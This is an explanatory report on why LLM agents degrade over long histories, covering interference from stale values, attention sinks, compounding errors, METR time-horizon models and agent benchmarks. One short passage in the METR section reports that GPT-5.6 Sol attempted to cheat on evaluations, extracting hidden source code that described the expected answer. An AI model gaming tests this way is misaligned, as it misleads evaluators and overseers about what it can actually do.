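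Wang and Sun also tried to rule out length as the cause by fixing the stream and varying how many of the 46 variables they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick got nearly everything right when asked about two variables, but less than 5% when asked about all 46. Length was therefore not the whole problem, but the test doesn't isolate interference because the model also had to give 23 times as many answers. *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) isolates interference better by varying the number of old values of a single variable and using unrelated lines to keep the input the same length. Without old values, Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect. With them, it made 333 errors, 331 of which were old values of the right variable.

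Qwen's internal state still held the current value when the model answered with an old one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the current value from that state, and in these cases it gave the current value an average probability of 85%. Attention helps to explain the wrong choice, since the share going to old values was 19 percentage points larger when Qwen failed than when it succeeded. To test whether this extra attention contributed to the error, the researchers replaced the keys of the old values with keys from a matching run that had succeeded. This closed 49% of the gap between the failed and successful runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value. Replacing the key of the current value made the error worse. These results are direct evidence for the account in which several old values jointly outweigh the current one.

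The effect also depends on later text. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, correcting the attention key of the latest update fixed 93% of failures when the question came immediately after the update, but only 9% when more conversation, including a mention of the old value, came in between. In Qwen, moving a mention of an old preference closer to the question raised the share of answers that gave the old preference from 15% to 37%, even though the text said the preference was no longer current. GPT-4o made no such errors. So a late note that an agent has abandoned a plan could make a weaker model more likely to return to that plan.

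Earlier text seems to disrupt recall more than later text does, which is a problem for agents because they mostly need the latest values. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) found that in all 39 models it tested, old values disrupted the recall of new ones more than the reverse.

### Position, attention sinks and training

If interference is the cause, a short history with many versions of a file should be harder for a model to use than a long history with only one version. Other proposed causes have different implications.

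One cause is position bias, the tendency to attend most to the beginning and end of the input. It would lead an agent to rely on its original instructions and latest results and neglect what it found in the middle of a run. An abandoned plan from the middle would then do little harm, but the agent would also learn little from a useful failed experiment there. Position bias looks less important than it did in 2023. Chroma found no notable effect of position, and Ye and colleagues describe the effect as less pronounced in modern models.

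Order also matters because most language models attend only to earlier tokens. In *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026), models answered multiple-choice questions about a passage. Blocking attention from the answer options to the passage reduced average accuracy across 21 models from 69% to 42%. Options placed before the passage can't attend to it either. Similarly, a model computes the attention keys for an old version of a file before it reads the edit that replaces it, so those keys can't mark the version as outdated. The model has to infer this from later text and the order of the versions.

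Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first few in the input, that absorb attention when nothing else is strongly relevant. Pei, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUSFT*, examined a 4,096-token agent transcript in Qwen2.5-7B after standard training. The first five tokens received 30.1% of the attention, while all the instructions and tool results together received 13.5%. A sink that takes the same fraction at every input length reduces all other shares proportionally. It therefore explains low attention to the evidence better than it explains why that attention falls as the input grows. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) argues that a fixed sink still does more harm in long inputs, where each useful token has less attention to lose. In an agent's history, a sink would take attention from both current and stale entries.

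Training may also contribute. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that when relevant facts are thinly scattered through filler, ordinary training may not teach a model to widen the gap in scores as inputs grow. If this is right, models with the same window should differ widely depending on their training, as Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did on MRCR. A model trained on many long runs could learn to give low scores to files that have since been replaced, while one trained mainly on short texts would be less likely to learn this. The evidence is mostly indirect, since companies rarely publish their training data.

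### Changing the model

If softmax spreads attention too thinly, one remedy is to modify it. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (Nakanishi, 2025) multiplies every score by s log N, where s is a constant and N is the input length. The evidence's lead in score then grows with the input. In the earlier example, its share of attention becomes approximately N^(sΔ) / (N^(sΔ) + N), which rises with N as long as sΔ is greater than 1. Models with this change were better at finding key information in long inputs. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) tests similar changes on collections of about a million tokens, along with a method that passes only the 256 highest-scoring documents to the later layers. Both approaches reduce the influence of filler, but neither would filter out a stale file that scores as high as the current one.

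Longer reasoning before answering is at best a partial remedy, according to Bansal and colleagues. They hid a one-line bug in up to 10,000 lines of code and an error in up to 500 bank transactions. Reasoning helped Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters when the input was short but hardly at all when it was long. Reasoning tokens draw on the input through the same attention as the answer does, so they can't recover evidence that the attention misses. But if a reasoning step does find the evidence, the model can repeat it near the answer. Bansal and colleagues' own solution is to run a few training steps on each new input to update the part of the model that produces attention queries. This raised Qwen3-4B's average scores by 12.6 and 14.1 points on subsets of two long-input benchmarks.

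FocuSFT, a method by Pei and colleagues, instead changes the model once, during fine-tuning, a late stage of training on examples of the desired behaviour. For each example, it first trains a small temporary add-on for two steps to focus the model on the relevant text. It then updates the model with the add-on in place and discards the add-on. During training, it also lets context tokens attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which removes the special position of the first few tokens. Pei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 agent transcripts of up to 4,096 tokens and tested it on BABILong, a set of questions about facts scattered through long texts.

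| Accuracy on BABILong (%) | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 70.2 | 62.6 | 47.4 | 33.2 |
| Two-way attention only | 65.4 | 57.6 | 46.0 | 33.0 |
| Temporary add-on only | 82.4 | 72.6 | 56.6 | 39.0 |
| FocuSFT (both) | 84.4 | 72.8 | 57.6 | 42.8 |

FocuSFT helps at every length, but accuracy still falls by 41.6 points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, compared with 37.0 after standard fine-tuning. It also reduced the share of attention going to the sink from 30.1% to 0.06%. That is probably not the main reason for the gains, because most of them came from the add-on, and two-way attention on its own made results slightly worse. On difficult science questions that the model answered using tools, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 19.4%. Training took 1.7 times as long, and Pei and colleagues have tried the method on only one model.

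### From small models to frontier agents

Researchers can measure attention only in models whose internals they can access, and nearly all such measurements come from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The softmax arithmetic applies to any model that uses standard attention, but a larger model may be much better at giving the right token a high score. Wang and Sun's finding about size and Guo and colleagues' tests of commercial models both suggest this. When the input contained 256 old values of one variable, GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of 36 trials, even after reasoning briefly, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly.

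More recent models can still fail when the updates depend on one another. Guo and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, both since superseded, complete logs of 2,048 operations, such as moving parcels between 16 warehouse slots, and asked about the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Opus 4.8's failures came from runs that reached the output limit. Given a summary of the final state, both models answered all 40 correctly. To answer from the full log, however, a model has to carry out a long chain of updates, and one mistake can make the answer wrong, so these failures don't show that old values distracted the models from the current one.

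Strong models had much less trouble with revised requirements, which are closer to what an agent usually has to keep track of. In purchasing and scheduling problems with changing constraints, four reasoning models each chose the best action on 88 to 95 of 96 prompts when they could see the full history. The remaining cases were invalid or cut-off outputs and technical failures, and none were choices based on an outdated constraint.

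## How errors add up over many steps

Even an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will probably make a mistake in a long run. If the steps are independent and p is the probability of getting one step right, the probability of getting all n steps right is p^n. For 100 steps, this is about 37% when p is 0.99 and 90% when p is 0.999.

By the same formula, success falls to 50% after ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that progress can therefore look slower than it is. A gain of 0.9 percentage points is barely visible on a test of single steps, but it lets an agent take ten times as many steps before its success rate falls to 50%.

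All of this assumes that every step is equally reliable and that the agent never repairs a mistake. Real agents often do repair them. A coding agent that misspells the name of a function gets an error message and corrects the spelling. If an agent repairs a share r of its mistakes before they do any damage, its probability of success becomes

[1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n.

At 99% accuracy per step, an agent that repairs half of its mistakes completes a 100-step task 61% of the time. If it repairs nine in ten, it succeeds 90% of the time, as often as an agent with 99.9% accuracy that repairs nothing. Agents probably repair a much smaller share of their mistakes in open-ended research than in coding, because a wrong conclusion produces no error message.

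Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 54.4% of the SWE-rebench problems in about 154 steps each. If every mistake were fatal, it would need to get about 99.6% of its steps right to reach that score. It probably makes many more mistakes than that rate implies and fixes most of them.

Context rot would make p or r fall as the history grows, but a success rate measured at only one task length is not enough to detect this. An error rate that climbs steadily from 0.1% to 1.9% over 100 steps gives the same 37% success as a constant rate of 1%. At 50 steps, however, success is 76% with the climbing rate and 61% with the constant one. Researchers therefore need to measure success at several lengths of the same task.

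*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) measured success at increasing lengths in 10,664 agent runs. For 28 of 36 combinations of model and task, the results fitted p^n, in which each of n steps has the same probability p of success, better than a straight line or a sudden drop. In the other eight, success dropped suddenly, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to a critical length. The paper compared only these three shapes, so a good fit for p^n doesn't rule out a gradual change in the error rate.

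### The half-life model

Most of the debate about longer tasks relies on METR's data, in which the tasks differ in content as well as length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version of p^n for these data that replaces the number of steps with t, the time a skilled human needs for the task. If an agent has a constant failure rate λ per human-minute, its probability of success is

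S(t) = e^(−λt).

Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula. The agent's 50% horizon is its half-life, ln 2 / λ, and doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. This doesn't depend on how anyone divides the task into steps. The model also predicts the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon:

ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.322.

Ord argued that the model fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best AI model at the time, the predicted 80% horizon was close to the measured one. The fit is worse for later AI models. The LessWrong post *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5, and the table adds METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, all from the original task suite.

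| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | Measured 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 44 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 93 min | 27 min |

METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons, while the half-life model predicts a factor of about three. Success on research tasks at OpenAI also falls more slowly with length than the model predicts. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives success rates of 46% for tasks of two to four hours and 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, whereas the model predicts that doubling the length would cut success from 46% to 21%.

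In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew the constant rate. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which adds a second number, k:

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if k is 1 and falls as t grows if k is below 1. Every model's k was below 1, typically about 0.6, and humans' was 0.37. With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon would be 15% of the 50% horizon, or 21 minutes for GPT-5 and 44 minutes for Opus 4.5. This is close to the measured horizon for GPT-5 but still too long for Opus 4.5. Ord was also puzzled by Opus 4.5 and suggested that the data for any single model may be too noisy.

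METR's curve can show a falling failure rate even if no agent's reliability changes during a task. The falling rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes more reliable per minute of work as its history grows. If it did mean that, it would be evidence against the idea that context rot limits long runs.

### Easy and hard tasks in one curve

Suppose that 70% of tasks suit an agent well, with a half-life of 600 minutes, and the other 30% suit it badly, with a half-life of 20 minutes. The failure rate stays constant within each kind of task. The overall success rate is

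S(t) = 0.7 × 2^(−t/600) + 0.3 × 2^(−t/20).

This gives a success rate of 80% at 27 minutes and 50% at 4 hours 49 minutes, matching both of METR's figures for Opus 4.5. At short lengths, most failures come from the hard tasks. At longer lengths, the agent fails almost every hard task, so any further decline in the success rate comes from the easy ones and is slow. Across all tasks, the failure rate seems to fall about tenfold. Ord had described this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

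METR's tasks do seem to vary this much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If GPT-5 had an even chance on every task, all six runs of a task would have the same outcome only 3% of the time.

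An agent's success rate may fall on longer tasks for reasons other than accumulated errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, as if the agent and the task were opponents in chess. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h succeeds on a task of length t with probability h / (h + t), so its 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. This ratio matches Claude 3.7 Sonnet's almost exactly, without any assumption about steps. For Opus 4.5, it predicts an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, which is still much too long.

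Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that if an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, the same curve of success rate against task length can come from tasks with falling, constant or rising failure rates. METR found such a ratio for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5.

Zhao's alternative is to compare repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, the probability that two runs both succeed is

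e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) = e^(−λ × 2t),

which is the probability of succeeding once on a task twice as long. The same relationship holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks, provided the mixture is the same at every length. If the failure rate rises during a task, double success is more common than this.

A rough check based on METR's description of GPT-5 suggests that the failure rate rises as a task goes on. If GPT-5 succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, two runs of a randomly chosen task should both succeed about 42% of the time. A curve of the type METR uses, drawn through GPT-5's two horizons, gives a success rate of 36% at twice the length.

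Zhao's full analysis of METR's data gave the same result for all five leading models on the original suite, using pairs of runs from different batches. On METR's newer suite, only three of the five models with enough data clearly showed a rising rate. When Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with human testers, none of the ten models clearly showed a rising rate. No model clearly showed a falling rate.

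So METR's data don't show whether agents become more or less reliable as they work. Zhao's calculation treats a two-hour task as a one-hour task continued for another hour, but a two-hour task might be more than twice as hard for an agent from the start. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that the time a task takes people is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. Only an experiment that varies the length of a single task can distinguish a decline in reliability during the work from greater difficulty at the start.

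### METR's current horizons

METR's latest results show models with much longer horizons than GPT-5 and Opus 4.5. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November 2026, is an update on models' abilities in AI research and development. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

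METR needed longer tasks because the best models had reached the 16-hour limit of its previous suite, Time Horizon 1.1. A model's horizon also depends on the tasks in the suite. GPT-5's 50% horizon was 137 minutes on the original suite and 214 minutes on Time Horizon 1.1 in January 2026. METR later made a correction that lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

Cheating makes the measurements even harder. In June, METR (2026) reported that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how METR detected and treated the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

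The older suite's tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and the human testers start with little background knowledge. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and their results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole. The November update includes some tasks that are more open-ended. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

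METR finds that agents usually finish a task several times faster than people do, largely by taking fewer actions. A task that takes a person a week therefore need not give the agent a long history. Agents could complete much longer tasks without overcoming context rot if they keep the number of steps small.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model's performance changed during a run by keeping every step equally hard. They gave the model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed and the named words gave it the plan, so any failure had to come from carrying out that plan.

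The experiment tested Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which were told to answer without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

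Accuracy on each turn also fell as the run went on. Sinha and colleagues marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later turns wrong. Accuracy might have fallen because the history got longer, or because the model was imitating its own mistakes.

Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the model's earlier answers and varying the share that were wrong. Even when every earlier answer was correct, the model was less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, which is context rot. Adding mistakes to the history lowered accuracy further, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text, since a series of mistakes is most likely to be followed by another mistake.

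Model size helped with only one of these problems. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect on turn 100 when the history was correct, but their accuracy fell when Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in it.

Reasoning solved the other problem, at least in this task. Qwen3 models with thinking mode on were just as accurate on turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. This could be because their training rewards correct answers. The models may also have worked out each turn afresh, because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the history and they did not refer back to their previous answers. Removing the earlier history also helped models without thinking mode, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

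Reasoning also let models carry out far more steps in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues measured how many words a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed at most six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176.

Most current agents use reasoning models, so self-conditioning of this simple kind may no longer be a serious problem. However, Sinha and colleagues report the effect in more realistic agent tests, including online shopping and questions that require tools. An agent also can't always work out each step afresh. If it wrongly concluded on the first day that a training method doesn't work, recalculating the latest result won't reveal the mistake.

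### Separate error rates within one step

Context rot and self-conditioning affect some parts of a step more than others. In the ledger task described earlier, Serval measured three kinds of error separately in Qwen3-8B, which again answered without reasoning.

| What the model had to do | Error rate before step 200 | Error rate after step 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise a code it had seen before | 0.19% | 1.1% |
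| Process the current record | about 0.4% throughout | about 0.4% throughout |
| Keep count of the records | 0 | 0 |

If the early error rate held for all 400 steps, 47% of runs would finish without an error in recognising codes. Using the later rate for the second half lowers the expected share to 7%. One run in 20 actually finished without such an error.

Part of this rise comes from the design, because the long-distance repeats that the model missed most often can appear only late in a run. Over distances of 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards, so recognition over short distances didn't get worse. Self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the error rate still rose from 3 in 2,682 to 5 in 385, though both error counts are very small.

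Keeping count requires only adding one to the previous answer, while the running total that Sinha and colleagues tested requires a lookup and a harder addition. This may explain why the count was perfect while their models soon lost track of the total. A single value of p for an agent therefore hides large differences between its tasks.

The count was also easy to disrupt with either irrelevant text or a wrong earlier answer. In a follow-up, Serval changed one of the model's previous answers to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in all 20 runs.

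The reminder also kept the model from losing count when irrelevant text was present. In 200-step runs, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in 19 of 20 when Serval added neutral text the same length as the reminder, and in none with the reminder itself. A single reminder was much less reliable. Of the 15 runs that received one after their first mistake, eight recovered for at least five steps, but four of those eight later went wrong again.

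Performance got worse when Serval repeated the rules of the task before every record, and the model made a code-recognition error within 25 steps in all eight runs. An agent may therefore benefit more from a short, accurate note about its current state than from another copy of its instructions. However, Serval's program always had the true count. A harness can count steps as reliably, but it can't determine which of a research agent's conclusions are true.

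Larger models were better at recognising codes. From step 173 onward, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 made recognition errors at about an eighth of the rate of the 8-billion model, and the 32-billion model at about one twenty-eighth. Counting errors of any kind, the largest model failed within 25 steps in five of its 20 runs and completed all 400 steps in six. When some runs fail early and others last, the average failure rate can fall over time even if every run has the same task, just as it can with a mixture of easy and hard tasks.

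These experiments use artificial tasks. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened more realistic ones by adding steps or combining several tasks. They collected over 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude agents working with websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They defined a task's length as the smallest number of actions that would complete it, so an agent's inefficiency didn't make a task count as longer. As tasks got longer, bad plans and forgotten information caused a larger share of the failures. The added steps often required extra decisions, so some of the planning failures may be due to harder tasks rather than a longer history.

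## What agents do wrong as tool output accumulates

Much of an agent's history is tool output, such as files, web pages and database records. Unlike a model in a single call, an agent chooses what to read, so it can also fail by not looking up information it needs. Researchers have lengthened agents' histories by enlarging the data behind a task, inserting records of unrelated work, and adding steps to the task. Enlarging the data or adding steps also gives the agent more to do, so it is hard to separate the effects of length and difficulty.

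### The same instructions with more data

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) kept an agent's instructions fixed and varied the amount of data it had to search. In one task, the agent has to find the details of final exams and enter them in a spreadsheet. Some exams are announced on Canvas, a website for university courses, and others in emails. A program can generate any number of courses, announcements and emails, and it adds complications such as courses with no exam. The agent works with simulated copies of the real services. At the end, a script compares the result with the correct one and marks the run as a success or a failure, with no partial credit.

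Zeng and colleagues measured the amount of data by using scripted tool calls to fetch everything an agent would need to read, then counting the tokens in the results. They built 15 tasks at seven sizes, from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, with five random versions of each task at each size. An agent's actual history can be shorter than this if the agent skips some of the data, or longer if it reads some of it twice. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved at five of the seven sizes.

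| Model | Context window (tokens) | 8,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200,000 | 96.0 | 84.0 | 65.3 | 34.0 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.2 (medium reasoning) | 400,000 | 72.0 | 60.0 | 52.0 | 38.7 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050,000 | 64.0 | 40.0 | 36.0 | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 130,000 | 78.7 | 61.3 | 45.3 | 10.7 | 6.7 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 200,000 | 69.3 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
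| GLM-4.7 | 200,000 | 76.0 | 42.7 | 28.0 | 10.7 | 5.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260,000 | 74.7 | 38.7 | 25.3 | 8.0 | 2.7 |

The average across the seven models fell from 76% with the least data to 10% with the most, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from last place to second.

Part of this fall comes from running out of context window. When a history grew too long for the model, the harness kept only the most recent text. With 128,000 tokens of data, Claude Opus 4.5's runs averaged 433,000 tokens, more than twice its window. Zeng and colleagues explain that the model repeated tool calls to recover what the harness had cut. These calls restore information the model no longer has, so they are not loops as the term is used here.

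At the same data size, Gemini 3 Flash's runs averaged 101,000 tokens, less than a tenth of its context window, yet it solved only a third as many tasks as it did with 8,000 tokens of data. Running out of context can't explain that decline.

Extra work may explain some of the decline. An agent with twice as many announcements and emails to process has twice as many chances to make a mistake. If the work grew in proportion to the data and the agent stayed equally reliable, its success rate would follow the formula p^n. Claude Opus 4.5 would then go from 96% at 8,000 tokens to 0.96^8, or 72%, at 64,000 and to 52% at 128,000. It actually scored 65.3% and 34.0%. Extra work, rather than context rot, could therefore account for most of its decline up to 64,000 tokens.

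This is only a rough estimate, since the 96% rests on three failures in 75 runs. The formula's prediction for GPT-5.2, that it would solve less than 1% of tasks at 128,000 tokens, is also far too low. Some tasks are probably hard for GPT-5.2 at any size, and the work probably doesn't grow in proportion to the data in every task. Scores improve when a program processes the data and passes only the results to the model. This suggests that the volume of text itself lowers scores somewhat, although a program is also less likely to skip an item.

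### Looking too little and stopping too soon

Zeng and colleagues describe four kinds of failure that they rarely saw with little data, and illustrate each with one run.

The first error is weaker reasoning. In the exam task, an agent ignored the exams listed in emails and never opened the Canvas page it needed to match each exam to its course. The second is a missed constraint. An agent had to record its results in an existing file without changing the column names, but it made up different names without opening the file. The third is misreported facts. An agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 but later recorded it as 2.46.

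The remaining kind is too little exploration, which can lead to premature stopping. In one task, an agent had to list all the products that met certain criteria in an online shop. It fetched the first 100 of more than 200 products, found none that qualified, and stopped without writing anything to the list. Zeng and colleagues think the long tool output led the model to treat those 100 products as the whole catalogue.

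A simpler explanation is that the agent always reads one page and stops, however much text it has already read. This works in a shop with fewer than 100 products, where the first page is the whole catalogue, but fails in a larger one. Researchers could test which explanation is right by keeping the shop at 200 products and varying how much unrelated text the agent reads beforehand.

In three of the four examples, the agent skipped a lookup it should have made. Only the wrong vibration level is clearly a mistake about text already in the history, which is the kind of mistake that tests such as MRCR measure. Improving a model's recall of its history won't help if the information was never there.

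Averages over all the runs also suggest that agents explore too little. For most models, the number of tool calls and the length of the run stopped growing once the data reached 96,000 tokens. At 128,000 tokens of data, the average Gemini 3 Flash run, including the model's own output, was shorter than the data. Models that retrieved more tool output tended to score higher, though a stronger model might both explore more and make better use of what it finds.

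The 15 tasks in LOCA-bench come from the 108 in *The Tool Decathlon* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), which are built around 32 applications such as email, online shops and company databases. The best model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved 38.6% of the 108 tasks. Depending on the model, about 15% to 35% of runs contained at least one overlong tool output, such as the full source code of a web page or the entire contents of a database. Most models succeeded less often in those runs, while a few did about equally well with or without overlong outputs.

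The two sets of runs cover different mixtures of tasks, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of length. According to Li and colleagues, the tasks with overlong outputs are often logically simple, so they may not be harder in other ways. But the agent's choices also affect how much output it gets. If an agent prints a whole database when it could have searched for one record, its poor judgement could cause both the long output and the failure.

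Li and colleagues also divided the Tool Decathlon tasks into three equal groups by the average number of turns the models took. Models generally succeeded less often in groups with more turns. However, the middle and longest groups were about equally difficult, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 both did better on the longest group than the middle one. The number of turns alone therefore doesn't explain why a task is hard. Li and colleagues suspect that models often end a task before they have explored enough.

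If they are right, turn counts are a misleading measure of task length, because a task that most models abandon early will look short. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which solved only 3.7% of the tasks, averaged 8 turns, while the other models averaged 16 to 29. More reasoning at each step did not make up for missing information either. GPT-5 solved 30.6% of the tasks at its normal reasoning setting and 29.0% at a higher one.

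### Unrelated work in the history

Adding text unrelated to the task is a cleaner way to test the effect of length. In *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents*, Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2025) split each of 56 web tasks into two parts, such as finding hotels near a particular airport and then finding restaurants near "that airport". To do the second part, the agent has to recall which airport it was. Between the two parts, they inserted records of other web tasks until the history was 25,000 to 150,000 tokens long.

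Chung and colleagues report in their abstract that success rates fell from 40–50% to less than 10%, and Albayaydh and colleagues repeat the claim in their synthesis. It does not hold for every model. With 150,000 tokens of history, GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7%, but o4-mini's fell only from 46.2% to 21.2%. Of the four models Chung and colleagues tested, only o4-mini had built-in reasoning.

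Part of the drop probably also comes from a change in the agent's starting page, not just from the length of the history. After inserting the unrelated records, Chung and colleagues moved the agent's browser to the page where the last unrelated task had ended. Without the records, the agent was still on the right website when the second part began. An agent with added history therefore had to find its way back, as it would have even after a short interruption. Success dropped sharply as soon as any history was added, which suggests that the change of page contributed. Comparing 25,000 with 150,000 tokens is fairer, because the agent starts on the wrong page in both cases. Agents did take more steps, relative to the number a person needed, as the history grew.

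Albayaydh and colleagues' breakdown shows that agents often failed to retrieve information, although the researchers attribute the failures mainly to agents losing sight of their goal and getting stuck in loops, not to retrieval. The agent never returned to the right website in 40% of runs with Llama 4, 41% with o4-mini, 48% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 72% with GPT-4.1. In most of these runs, it carried on with the last unrelated task. One agent kept searching for restaurants on Yelp when it should have been looking for a map of the Six Flags park in Mexico.

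In another 43% of runs, Llama 4 returned to the right website but still failed. When the researchers had the models summarise the relevant history before each action, some wrote a useful summary but then continued with the unrelated task. This resembles Du and colleagues' finding that models can recite the facts they need and still fail to use them.

Agents in this experiment ran out of steps far more often than they stopped too early. They ran out because they were either stuck in a loop or making slow progress. Premature stopping ended 2.7% of o4-mini's runs and 16.4% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, with the other two models in between. In one case, the agent remembered to search for cruises on a particular company's website but forgot that the cruises had to go from Miami to the Bahamas, and it stopped after a general search. The mix of errors showed no clear trend as the history grew.

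So agents seemed to stop sooner when there was more relevant data to read, but not when the extra text was irrelevant. They may be misjudging how much is left to read, which would explain this pattern better than a long history making them give up. The evidence is weak because the two experiments used different tasks and models, and newer models have replaced all of those tested. But if agents do misjudge how much is left, shortening the history would do little to prevent premature stopping. The agent would need a reason to check whether it had seen everything, such as a tool result showing "100 of 240 products".

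### More steps in the task

Wang and colleagues varied the number of actions a task requires in their HORIZON tests. They added one or two permission checks at a time to operating-system tasks and two or three filtering operations to database tasks. For websites and simulated robots, they mostly combined several tasks into one. Success dropped sharply at a certain point instead of falling steadily with each addition. That point came very early for web tasks and later for operating systems and databases. Past it, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 performed about equally badly in every area except robotics.

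The researchers had a language model sort the failed runs into seven categories by cause. Two of these roughly correspond to context rot and running out of context window. In "catastrophic forgetting", the agent ignores something that is still in its history. For example, a shopping agent filters for new products but later adds a "Renewed" one to the cart. In "memory limitation", the information is no longer in the history, as when an agent scrolls through a long list of a project's contributors and the harness drops the earlier entries to make room.

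Wang and colleagues conclude that the share of planning and memory failures grows with task length, but their main chart of error types can't show this because it combines tasks of all lengths within each area. Across all areas, forgetting, memory limits and false assumptions made up 27.5% of the failures. The rest were planning errors, misunderstood instructions, problems with the environment, and early mistakes that led to later ones.

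These figures suggest that memory is not the main reason agents fail, even on long tasks. But its role could be larger than they indicate because, as the researchers point out, a bad plan can result from a forgotten constraint. The categories are also hard to apply consistently. Two human experts who labelled 40 failed runs reached an agreement of 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model reached 0.84 with one human annotator, which shows that it can reproduce that person's judgements but not that they are right.

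### Results that seem to show no decline

Not every test finds that agents get worse. *LoCoBench-Agent* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 8,000 coding scenarios in software projects of 10,000 to 1 million tokens. Their "comprehension" scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 at every project size, and several models did slightly better on the largest projects than on the smallest.

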